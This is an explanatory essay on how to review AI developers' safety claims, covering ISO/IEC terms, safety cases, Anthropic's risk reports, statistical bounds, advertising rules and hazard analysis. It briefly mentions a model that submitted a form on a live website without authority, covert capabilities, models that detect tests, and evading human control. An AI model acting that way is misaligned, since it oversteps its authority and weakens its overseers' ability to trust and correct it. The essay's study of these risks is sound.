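# Structured review of safety claims made about AI systems

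## What a safety claim is and what a review of one examines

A safety claim is a statement, explicit or implied, that the risk from an AI system is acceptable for some use. AI developers make such claims when they release a model, report on its risks and advertise it. Customers, regulators, company directors and the public then have to decide how far to believe these claims, usually without seeing the tests behind them. In a structured review, the reviewer establishes exactly what the developer has claimed, then examines the harms, the people affected, the controls, the argument and the risk that remains.

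### What "safe" means

The vocabulary is older than AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) keep a common set of definitions for people who write safety standards for any product. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014) defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Work on AI often adds damage to institutions. For example, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts serious disruption of "the social and political order" as a catastrophe, alongside mass deaths and huge economic losses.

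A hazard is a potential source of harm, which in an AI system means a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm. The chain of events from hazard to harm is a risk pathway. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of then avoiding or limiting the harm. A control is any measure meant to reduce a risk, and AI companies tend to call it a "safeguard" or "mitigation". Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

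An incident reported in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) illustrates these terms. Claude, the company's model, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The hazard is the model's readiness to act on live websites without authority. Exposure begins when someone connects the model to the open web, the hazardous event is the submission, and harm would follow if an office acted on the form before anyone withdrew it. Requiring a person to approve each submission would be a control, and the residual risk would then include forms that a tired approver accepts by mistake. Anthropic judged that this case and similar ones had minimal real-world impact.

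ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The guide's first edition used "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a wording taken from an earlier guide. The current edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, and under either definition, a safe system can still carry some risk. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Calling a system safe therefore means that its remaining risk is no greater than the level society accepts in that context. The remaining risk can be measured or estimated, but the level to compare it with is a value judgement that no test of a model can supply.

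According to ISO/IEC, that judgement depends on society's values, the gap between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, its suitability for its purpose, and cost. ISO/IEC also wants the acceptable level of risk reviewed as technology and knowledge improve. A product can therefore stop being safe without any change in its behaviour, because a lower risk has become affordable. The judgement also depends on where the product is used, since an employer can train staff and make them wear protective equipment, and a household mostly cannot. The same difficulty arises when hospital staff use an AI model under supervision and teenagers use it alone at home, because a single verdict of "safe" has to cover both.

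### Where the claims appear

The definition refers to society, but AI developers set many of the thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for assessing and reducing risk. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes that include new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. A framework contains an implied safety claim that a model below its thresholds is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues point out that this claim needs its own justification, because showing that a company followed its framework does not show that the framework was adequate.

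A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and controls. Alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic (2026) rated this risk "very low". The executive summary originally gave the rating as "low", and Anthropic corrected it on 25 June 2026 to match the body of the card.

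Risk reports are published regularly, every three to six months in Anthropic's case, and give the company's estimate of the risk from its models. Anthropic's February 2026 report aimed to evaluate the catastrophic risk its systems posed. By August, the company had raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August report also covered "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic had no plan to release. Outsiders might otherwise have learned little about it, because system cards come out with releases.

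A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable for a stated use. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, has much of this form, though it isn't called a safety case. Anthropic argued that the model posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It excluded cases driven mainly by people's harmful intentions, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

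Safety claims are loosest in marketing. On its web pages, Anthropic's standard description of itself is "an AI safety and research company" working on "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". "Safety" here describes a field of work, but a customer could easily read it as a claim about the products. ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives because people are likely to read them as an assurance that there is no risk. They recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", and "slip resistant" over "safe" for a floor covering.

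### The origin in safety engineering

Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill people, such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in these industries used to assure safety by following set design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case makes the company responsible for arguing that its system is safe enough, and the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations began to require an approved safety case before granting a licence. The British Ministry of Defence asks for one with all the equipment it acquires, and the use of safety cases has also spread through aviation. Some engineers think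 safety cases create false confidence, but most practitioners consider them effective.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for an imaginary AI model. Its objective is to keep the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The number is only an illustration of how a judgement about acceptable risk can be written down. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once improvements use up that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

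That expiry clause matters more for AI than for an aircraft. Engineers build a flight control system to a specification and freeze its software once it is certified. Developers learn much of what an AI model can do only after training it, and a supplier may change, without notice, the model that a customer's product uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, most of them about AI, and found that at most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

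### Three kinds of claim

Lee and colleagues also sorted the claims they found. Some are direct assertions, for example that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved company settings. A direct assertion can also be comparative, for example that the new version is at least as safe as the old one on a given set of misuse tests. Comparative claims are attractive when nobody can quantify absolute risk, but they offer little reassurance if nobody has established how safe the older system is. The review found that they often didn't discuss how well this had been established.

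Other claims hold only under stated constraints. For example, a system may be safe when authorised employees use it with text-only input drawn from internal data. The claim no longer holds if someone uploads an image or shares a password with an unauthorised colleague, so a reviewer looks for evidence that something enforces the constraints. Another such claim is that the system is safe within a tested range, and stops or hands over to a person when it leaves that range. This claim also requires evidence that the system can detect when it has left the range.

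Capability claims rest on what a model can or cannot do. The limit may lie outside the model, as when engineers cut off its internet access or let it run only approved tools, or inside it, because it lacks some knowledge or was trained to refuse. Lee and colleagues count a filter that blocks dangerous requests as an outside control and a trained refusal as an internal property, even though a user may see the same message in both cases. An engineer can inspect a network connection, but a model's inability is harder to establish. The usual evidence is that the model failed a test, and a model can fail because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Anthropic's August argument about misalignment begins with a claim of this sort, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

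The categories overlap, as Lee and colleagues expect. For example, Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 is a direct assertion of very low risk, with a constraint that excludes deliberate human harm. A reviewer who treats the claim only as an assertion will miss that exclusion.

### Testing a model and reviewing a claim

Testing a model means giving it tasks and measuring what happens. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effect on people, such as uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. CSET stresses that both give proxies for the real risk, because testers do not carry out a biological attack to find out whether a chatbot helps. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues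 (2026)
presented evaluations by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, of how well public models do work relevant to AI research. They found that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

A reviewer checks whether an already written conclusion follows from the evidence offered for it. The review need not involve the model. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions.

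A conclusion can be right while the case for it is poor, because the two activities answer different questions. For part of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. A reviewer can also accept one conclusion and doubt a related one. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

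In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, questions whether reviewing claims is the best use of outside experts. Cotra argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the field most needs far more concrete evidence, which outsiders should help to produce and publish as scientists would. The objection is strong where the measurements do not yet exist, since careful reading will not create them. But a buyer or a regulator often has to decide before the science is done, and a finding that a claim is too vague to assess is useful to them.

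### The questions in order

The order matters because each answer narrows the next question. A reviewer can't judge whether the controls are sufficient before knowing which harms they are meant to prevent. Some reviewers score the answers against a rubric, and others write them up in prose. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's 2026 documents.

1. What is claimed? The reviewer pins down the statement, the system and version, the use and the period. In August the claim was that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low, and it mainly concerned Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

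2. Which harms does the claim cover? The reviewer compares the developer's list with the harms that the system could plausibly cause, including those from predictable misuse. A reader of the Opus 4.6 report who worries about criminals using the model has to look elsewhere.

3. Whose interests were represented? ISO/IEC begin their own procedure for reducing risk by identifying the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and anyone else the product affects. A reviewer also asks who had a say in setting the tolerable level.

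4. Which controls are in place, and who has tested them? The controls that Anthropic lists include monitoring of internal use, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), review of code changes, and security for the files that hold the trained model. ISO/IEC rank a design that removes the hazard above guards, and guards above instructions to users, because guards fail and people ignore instructions.

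5. Does the argument support the conclusion? Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment which it has not detected is "very unlikely". It offers four supporting claims, and in each of them its own wording is weaker, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose that each cuts the odds of hidden misalignment fivefold: together they would cut them 625-fold. If one blind spot undermines all four, the true reduction could be close to fivefold, or smaller still. The reviewer therefore has to look for shared weaknesses, such as a model that recognises when it is being tested, which Anthropic itself lists as a limitation.

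6. What risk remains, and for whom? "Very low but not negligible" describes the size of a residual risk without identifying the risk-bearers, the people who suffer the harm if it comes true. They may include people who have never used the model.

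## Why an unqualified claim of safety is hard to evaluate

An unqualified claim is a safety claim made without stating the harms, people, use, level of risk or period it covers. "This chatbot is safe for children" is a typical example. A parent who reads it on a download page will probably assume it covers everything parents worry about. A reviewer has to find out how much of that the company meant to claim.

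### What the sentence leaves open

"This chatbot" could mean the language model alone or the whole product, with its filters, memory, web search and parental controls. Tests with the controls switched on don't cover a child who has switched them off, and tests of last month's version may not cover this month's. Technical documents can have the same ambiguity. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether Google DeepMind's term "AI model" included such additions.

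A company that simply calls its chatbot safe for children leaves out which harms it means. The chatbot might produce sexual content, encourage self-harm, give wrong medical advice or collect personal data. It might also keep a child awake until two in the morning, which a test of individual replies would miss. The company also leaves out the acceptable failure rate, so it could mean that harmful replies never occur or that they are rare enough. Whether they are rare enough depends on the alternative, which might be a search engine, a rival chatbot, last year's version or no chatbot at all. The choice of alternative matters for a lonely teenager with nobody else to ask. The claim also has no end date, so readers can't tell how long it is meant to hold.

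The phrase "for children" covers a six-year-old who believes the chatbot is a person, a sixteen-year-old who wants help with chemistry homework, and a child with an eating disorder, for whom ordinary diet tips can be dangerous.

Because of these gaps, the company and its critic can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the claim is true. Suppose the company runs 10,000 simulated conversations, and the child mentions self-harm in 100 of them. The chatbot gives a harmful reply in 12 conversations, including 10 of those 100. The claim is true if "safe" means that fewer than 1% of all conversations go wrong, because the rate is 0.12%, but false if it means that no group of children faces a rate above 1%, because the rate is 10% for children who mention self-harm.

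Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, found a similar split with real models. They put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had another AI model score the safety of each answer twice, first for a generic user and then for a particular user whose profile a professional in healthcare or financial advice had written. The same answers scored 5 out of 7 ("safe") for the generic user but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. The exact scores depend on the scale and the judging model, which the team did not formally check against human experts, but the drop appeared with all three models and in both subjects.

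Users could help by telling the chatbot about themselves, so the team also added up to five personal details to each question. The added details did not fully close the gap, even when the professionals had ranked which ones mattered most for safety.

A version of the chatbot claim that evidence could refute might read:

> Version 4 of this chatbot, used in our own app with teen mode on, will encourage self-harm or explain how to do it in fewer than 1 in 10,000 English-language conversations in which a user aged 13 to 17 mentions self-harm. This claim applies until 30 June 2027 or until we change the model, whichever comes first. Two clinicians independent of the company will judge the replies.

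This claim would work poorly as an advertisement, and it covers only one harm, one age group and one language. A parent would need several more like it to get near the reassurance the original seemed to offer. Whether 1 in 10,000 is tolerable remains a value judgement, but people can now argue about it, and testers know what to count.

An unqualified claim of safety may still be true. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod for a car. The rod is just as safe whether or not a safety standard for it exists, but it would be unwise to use it without one. Similarly, a vague description from its maker doesn't make a chatbot dangerous, but it gives a buyer less reason to rely on it.

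### Herley's asymmetry

Even when a safety claim is specified in detail, it remains unclear what evidence could establish it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, noted that one successful attack shows that a computer system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure. A system with no known flaws may still have undiscovered ones.

An unqualified claim of safety is hard to evaluate because people want protection from future attacks, and observations cover only the past. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't show that the password is secure, but it also doesn't refute an expert who predicts that somebody will guess it, because the prediction has no deadline.

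Herley mainly criticized security advice of the form "you are not secure unless you do this". Refuting such advice would require finding a secure system whose owner ignored it, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. New attacks, real or imagined, can therefore add to the list of required measures, but no observation can remove one. Herley looked at the usual rules for passwords, such as changing them regularly and never writing them down, and found that none was backed by a testable claim with supporting evidence.

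Much of this applies to AI whenever someone is trying to make the system misbehave. A thousand failed attempts to trick a chatbot into a forbidden answer do not rule out success on the next one. Safeguards can also accumulate, as password rules did, because a hypothetical attack can justify another filter, and a year without attacks doesn't show that the filter was unnecessary. Mathematical proofs of security help less than one might hope because they rest on assumptions about what attackers can do.

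In one respect, the AI claim is harder to refute than a security claim. A break-in refutes the claim that a system is secure against break-ins, but a single harmful reply to a child doesn't refute "this chatbot is safe for children", because "safe" in the ISO/IEC sense allows for some harm. Unless the company has stated a rate, it can describe any failure as part of the tolerable risk, so the claim can be neither confirmed nor refuted. Herley also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, but a teenager who follows a chatbot's bad diet advice may fall ill months later without anyone connecting the illness with the chatbot.

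Accidental failures are easier to evaluate. No attacker is searching for them, so they tend to occur at rates that a tester can estimate from a sample, as a factory estimates its share of faulty parts. Such an estimate never proves that a system is safe, but it can support an upper bound on how often the system fails in a stated use.

The usual reply to Herley is that a bounded claim can be refuted, and Herley agrees. The person making the claim has to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false. For example, a company could predict that a self-harm filter will reduce its chatbot's harmful replies in a set of simulated conversations chosen by outsiders. The conditions have to be precise. Herley's example of an imprecise one is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because after any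 failed attack someone can say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. The measure also has to matter under the stated conditions, since lifeboats make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks.

Narrowing a bounded safety claim makes it easier to test, but more harm may then fall outside it. A company can meet every safety goal it has written down and still suffer an attack that nobody considered. A reviewer who has checked a bounded claim therefore still has to ask how much of the risk it covers.

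### Is safety a property of the model?

Many safety claims are about a model. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model alone. The harm depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and in what setting, and the model often lacks that information.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a malicious web page or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could make the model refuse all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails. They see the same pattern in biology, where most questions that someone developing a weapon would ask are also questions about ordinary bioengineering.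 Propagandists, similarly, can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses for phishing.

Safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models is mostly "upstream", meaning that it looks at properties such as the ability to evade human control, whatever the application. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop also agreed that harm depends on context. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone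 who needs assistance.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, applies the point to the safety frameworks of AI companies. Singhal defines security as keeping a system inside boundaries its owner has drawn, and safety as society tolerating the risk from the whole system, people included. Locking a gun in a box makes it secure, but a society in which people do not shoot each other owes its safety more to laws, training and norms than to the lock. Singhal concludes that the frameworks mostly provide security, because the developers write the thresholds and then judge whether the model stays within them, but accepts that such boundaries can still lower the risk. The distinction is useful because evidence that a model stayed within its limits is a weaker finding than evidence that few people came to harm.

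Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they expect it to apply less strongly to accidents or bias. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies with cases where it makes sense to act on the model itself. Cullen argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

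That reply concerns where to put the protections. A stronger one concerns what a model can do at all. *AI as systems not just models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers usually test a model inside some system, with instructions and tools, and adjust that system to get the best result. The reported score is therefore roughly the maximum over the systems that someone could build on the model:

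score(model) ≈ max score(system), over all systems built on that model

If even the most capable system built on a model cannot write a working computer virus, the model is safe in that respect, whoever uses it and in whatever context. A safety claim about a model can therefore be meaningful if it describes the worst case.

A safety claim about all systems is hard to verify because testers can try only some of them, and a new tool or better instructions can raise the maximum capability after release. Such a claim also becomes unavailable as models improve, because a model that is good at biology cannot be safe through ignorance of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example has become less applicable for a different reason. A model that acts as an agent may build the web page as well as write the email, and then has information about the email's purpose, although a careful criminal can still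 hide that purpose by splitting the work between separate sessions.

The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the kind of claim. Tests of the model can support a claim that it lacks an ability, but a claim about what happens to children who use a chatbot needs evidence about the children, the app and the adults around them. Lee and colleagues take a similar view of AI systems in general, holding that a safety assessment has to include the surrounding system and how changes in context alter the risk.

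### How many clean tests are enough

Even if the company has named one harm and one use, and its tests found no failures, a failure could still happen. Surgeons faced the same problem when keyhole surgery spread and some reported series of operations without a death or complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication absent from a series can still occur, and recommended a simple formula from the statistician Hanley, which statisticians call the rule of three.

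Let *p* be the chance that the system fails in any one test. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in another, the chance that all *n* tests are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

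*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works well above about 30 tests. The table applies it to a chatbot that people use a million times a day.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
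| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

A thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a system used a million times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Herley describes the same problem with rare attacks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to watch millions of users for several years to see whether a defence made a significant difference.

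The true rate may be far lower than the bound, so the bound is not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using such bounds in later decisions for the sake of caution, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". The alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with prior knowledge. If an analyst treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, 1,000 clean tests give an average estimate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. Neither uses any knowledge about chatbots, so a reviewer should ask what went into a reassuring estimate besides the tests.

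The same mathematics shows how evidence could refute the rewritten claim about self-harm. Suppose testers collect 30,000 suitable conversations. If they found no harmful replies, that would support a rate below 1 in 10,000 at the 95% level. Seven or more harmful replies would count strongly against the claim, because a chatbot with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce that many only about 3% of the time. One to six would leave the matter unsettled, and the company would need more tests.

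All these figures assume that the tests are independent and that the graders catch every failure, which is often untrue of AI tests. If a set of 1,000 prompts consists of 50 questions, each worded 20 ways, and the chatbot treats the wordings alike, the company effectively has 50 tests and the bound rises to about 6%. If the graders miss half of the harmful replies, the bound doubles.

The tests also may not resemble real use. A tester typically sends a short, clear question, while a teenager may talk to a chatbot every evening for months. The bound applies to real use only if the sample contains the kinds of conversation real users have, in the same proportions. Adding more short questions makes the bound look better without covering long conversations. It also doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

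Adversaries cause a deeper problem because they search for a prompt that works and then reuse it. A prompt that no ordinary user would write in a million conversations can succeed nearly every time once somebody posts it online. The failure rate in ordinary use therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate under attack. A company can hire people to attack the chatbot and report how long they took to succeed, but the result depends on the attackers' skill as well as the chatbot's resistance.

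### How regulators treat similar wording

Regulators have met the same problem in other markets. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, addresses environmental claims in its *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), known as the Green Guides. According to the guides, unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly" are "difficult to interpret and likely convey a wide range of meanings". Some buyers will conclude that the product does no environmental harm. Companies must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of a claim before they make it. They are very unlikely to be able to do this for such broad claims, so the FTC tells them not to make them.

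A company can solve this by narrowing the claim. "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" is acceptable if the qualification is prominent, the company can show that essentially the whole product is recycled, the recycling makes the product better for the environment overall, and nothing else in the advertisement misleads. The FTC considers "Greener than our previous packaging" deceptive if the only improvement is that the packaging is 15% lighter, because customers would expect other significant improvements. It also objects to advertising a rug as having "50% more recycled content than before" when its recycled fibre has gone from 2% to 3%. "Safer than our previous model" is open to both objections, because the improvement may be narrower or smaller than customers would expect.

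The guides do not have the force of law, so to act against a company, the FTC has to prove that the particular claim was deceptive or unfair under its general statute. The text is also old. The National Law Review reported that commentators expected a revision in 2024, but it did not appear.

The rule for pesticides is stricter. *Labeling Requirements for Pesticides and Devices*, in section 156.10 of title 40 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, lists "safe", "harmless" and "nontoxic to humans and pets" among the statements that make a label unlawful, even with a qualifier such as "when used as directed". It also bars vague comparisons such as "Among the least toxic chemicals known". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to accept a label before it registers the product. Its *Label Review Training* teaches reviewers that such words are "always" unacceptable, and adds "trusted" to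 the list.

Pesticide labels must carry hazard warnings, the pests and places the product is for, the dose, and any limits on use. This information lets buyers judge the risk without the manufacturer telling them the product is safe. An AI company could do something similar by publishing tested uses, known failures and necessary precautions. The comparison is limited because a pesticide has a fixed list of ingredients and a short list of approved uses, and a general chatbot has neither.

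A European Union directive against misleading environmental claims took effect on 27 September 2026. *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026) describes it as stricter and more prescriptive than its predecessor. Companies can no longer sell products with generic claims such as "green" or "climate neutral", but *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) notes that they have no clear way to prove that a claim is true. A ban on "safe" in AI marketing would have the same problem, since somebody would still have to decide which tests are good enough to support narrower claims.

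Vague wording can protect a company in court. The District of Columbia is suing four oil companies over their advertising, and in late 2026 the FTC sided with the companies in its *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae*. The FTC argued that broad advertisements about reputation and sustainability are "puffery", meaning talk too general to mislead a reasonable consumer. It also defended the companies' narrower "cleaner" and "greener" claims about particular products, because it said they were properly qualified. If courts apply the puffery argument to AI, a company that advertises its commitment to safety may face less legal risk than one that publishes a failure rate later found to be wrong.

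## Checking which harms the claim covers

Once a developer has replaced "safe" with a list of harms, the reviewer next looks for plausible harms that the list leaves out. Developers state some omissions explicitly. Others are harder to spot because they result from a definition, such as a harm threshold that only mass-casualty events meet, or from a set of tests that happens to include no long conversations.

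### Comparing the claim with a taxonomy

The quickest method is to compare the claim with a taxonomy, an organised list of harms, compiled by someone other than the developer. One of the largest for AI is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of the AI system itself.

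The reviewer goes through the taxonomy and records whether the developer tested for each harm, handles it under another policy, excludes it with a reason, or doesn't mention it. For each unmentioned harm, the reviewer tries to write a risk pathway for this particular product. If no plausible pathway exists, the omission doesn't matter. The developer of a dictation tool, for example, doesn't need to discuss nerve gas. If a plausible pathway does exist, the reviewer asks the developer for the missing evidence.

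The maker of a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, might claim that it is safe for adults and offer tests for hateful language and leaked personal data. Those tests cover parts of two domains. Under the human-computer interaction domain, the reviewer can write a pathway the tests would not detect, in which a user talks to the app every night, loses touch with friends, and has nobody to call when things get worse.

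Taxonomies sort harms by different criteria. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks along seven dimensions, including intent and reach, and maps pathways from hazard to harm. The six include gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, which a list organised by type of weapon would miss. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of a report on AI safety and security, sorts by cause. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI takes actions that it knows the developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms that the AI causes without realising it, and structural risks arise among many agents with no single one at fault.

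Sorting harms by cause helps a reviewer find those that fall between two categories. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to steal one company's files, and while doing so the agent disables a hospital's network, which the criminal never wanted. A misuse team would test whether the model refuses to steal, and a misalignment team would test whether it oversteps honest users' instructions, but neither would test how far it oversteps a thief's instructions. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 left such a gap by excluding harm that people cause deliberately. A reviewer can look for these combinations by drawing a grid with the causes as both rows and columns and trying to write a pathway for each cell.

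A completed checklist can still mislead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a 29-author survey hosted by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, repeats a warning from Koessler and Schuett that although taxonomies reduce blind spots, they take a long time to develop and can convey a false sense of completeness when there is little data behind them. Taxonomies are also general, so a heading like "overreliance" is useful but doesn't identify when in a conversation a particular app does damage.

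### Working back from losses with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) fills in that detail. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and John Thomas set out the method in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Leveson was concerned with accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. With many older techniques, analysts look for parts that break. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, they divide a system into elements and ask how each could fail.

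The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. For the companion chatbot talking to a distressed user, these could be the user's death or injury and the loss of the people the user relies on. The analysts then name the hazards, such as a user in danger having no way to get human help.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. The company directs the chatbot through training, instructions and filters. The chatbot influences the user through its replies, and its only information about the user's condition comes from the user's messages. The company may see only weekly statistics. The diagram should also include a billing system, because it determines when a free session ends.

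For each action in the diagram, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe to omit it, perform it wrongly, mistime it, stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table applies this question to the action of urging the user to contact a crisis line or a trusted person.

| Way of going wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted | The user doesn't expect to be alive next week, and the chatbot carries on with a romantic role play. |
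| Wrongly given | The user is grieving but in no danger. The chatbot recites a hotline number at every mention of the funeral, and the user stops confiding in it or anyone else. |
| Mistimed | The chatbot suggests help after an hour of agreeing that everything is hopeless. |
| Stopped too soon | The user types "forget it, I'm fine", and the chatbot goes back to small talk for the rest of the night. |

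The same questions apply to keeping the conversation going. If the chatbot continues too long, the user may never ring anyone. If it stops too soon, perhaps because of a daily limit on free messages, a user in crisis sees a request for payment. In that case the model replied well and the billing system worked as intended, so a search for faulty parts would find nothing.

Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. The chatbot may treat a real threat as part of the story. The filter may read one message at a time and miss a user's decline over three weeks, or training may have rewarded long sessions. Each cause leads to a requirement, such as that the app must not end a conversation over payment while the user is in danger. The reviewer can then look for evidence that the company meets each requirement. Tests of single replies give some evidence about whether the system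 fails to act, but almost none about whether it stops acting too soon.

STPA takes a lot of work and yields no probabilities. It also depends heavily on the initial list of losses. If nobody lists lost friendships, the later steps won't add them. Reviewers can therefore take the losses from a taxonomy and use STPA to work out how they could come about. Ziosi and colleagues don't discuss STPA in their account of risk identification, but they see a difficulty with older methods of this kind, such as hazard and operability studies, in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Engineers developed these methods for bounded, predictable systems, and they are harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A companion app with one kind of user is manageable, but a model that also writes code and runs errands would need a separate analysis for each use.

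### What three companies track

AI companies' safety frameworks list the harms that can delay a release. These frameworks go out of date quickly. Three versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as a framework for "addressing catastrophic risks", took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The comparison below uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025, and the three threat models in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. A reviewer would need to check each column against any later edition.

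| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Core threat model | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Outside the core threat models | Tracked |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Core threat model | Tracked |
| Misaligned models | Under research | Core threat model | Exploratory approach |
| Manipulation of people | Other policies | Outside the core threat models | Tracked |
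| Ordinary errors | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Harm from many interacting systems | Outside | Outside | Outside |

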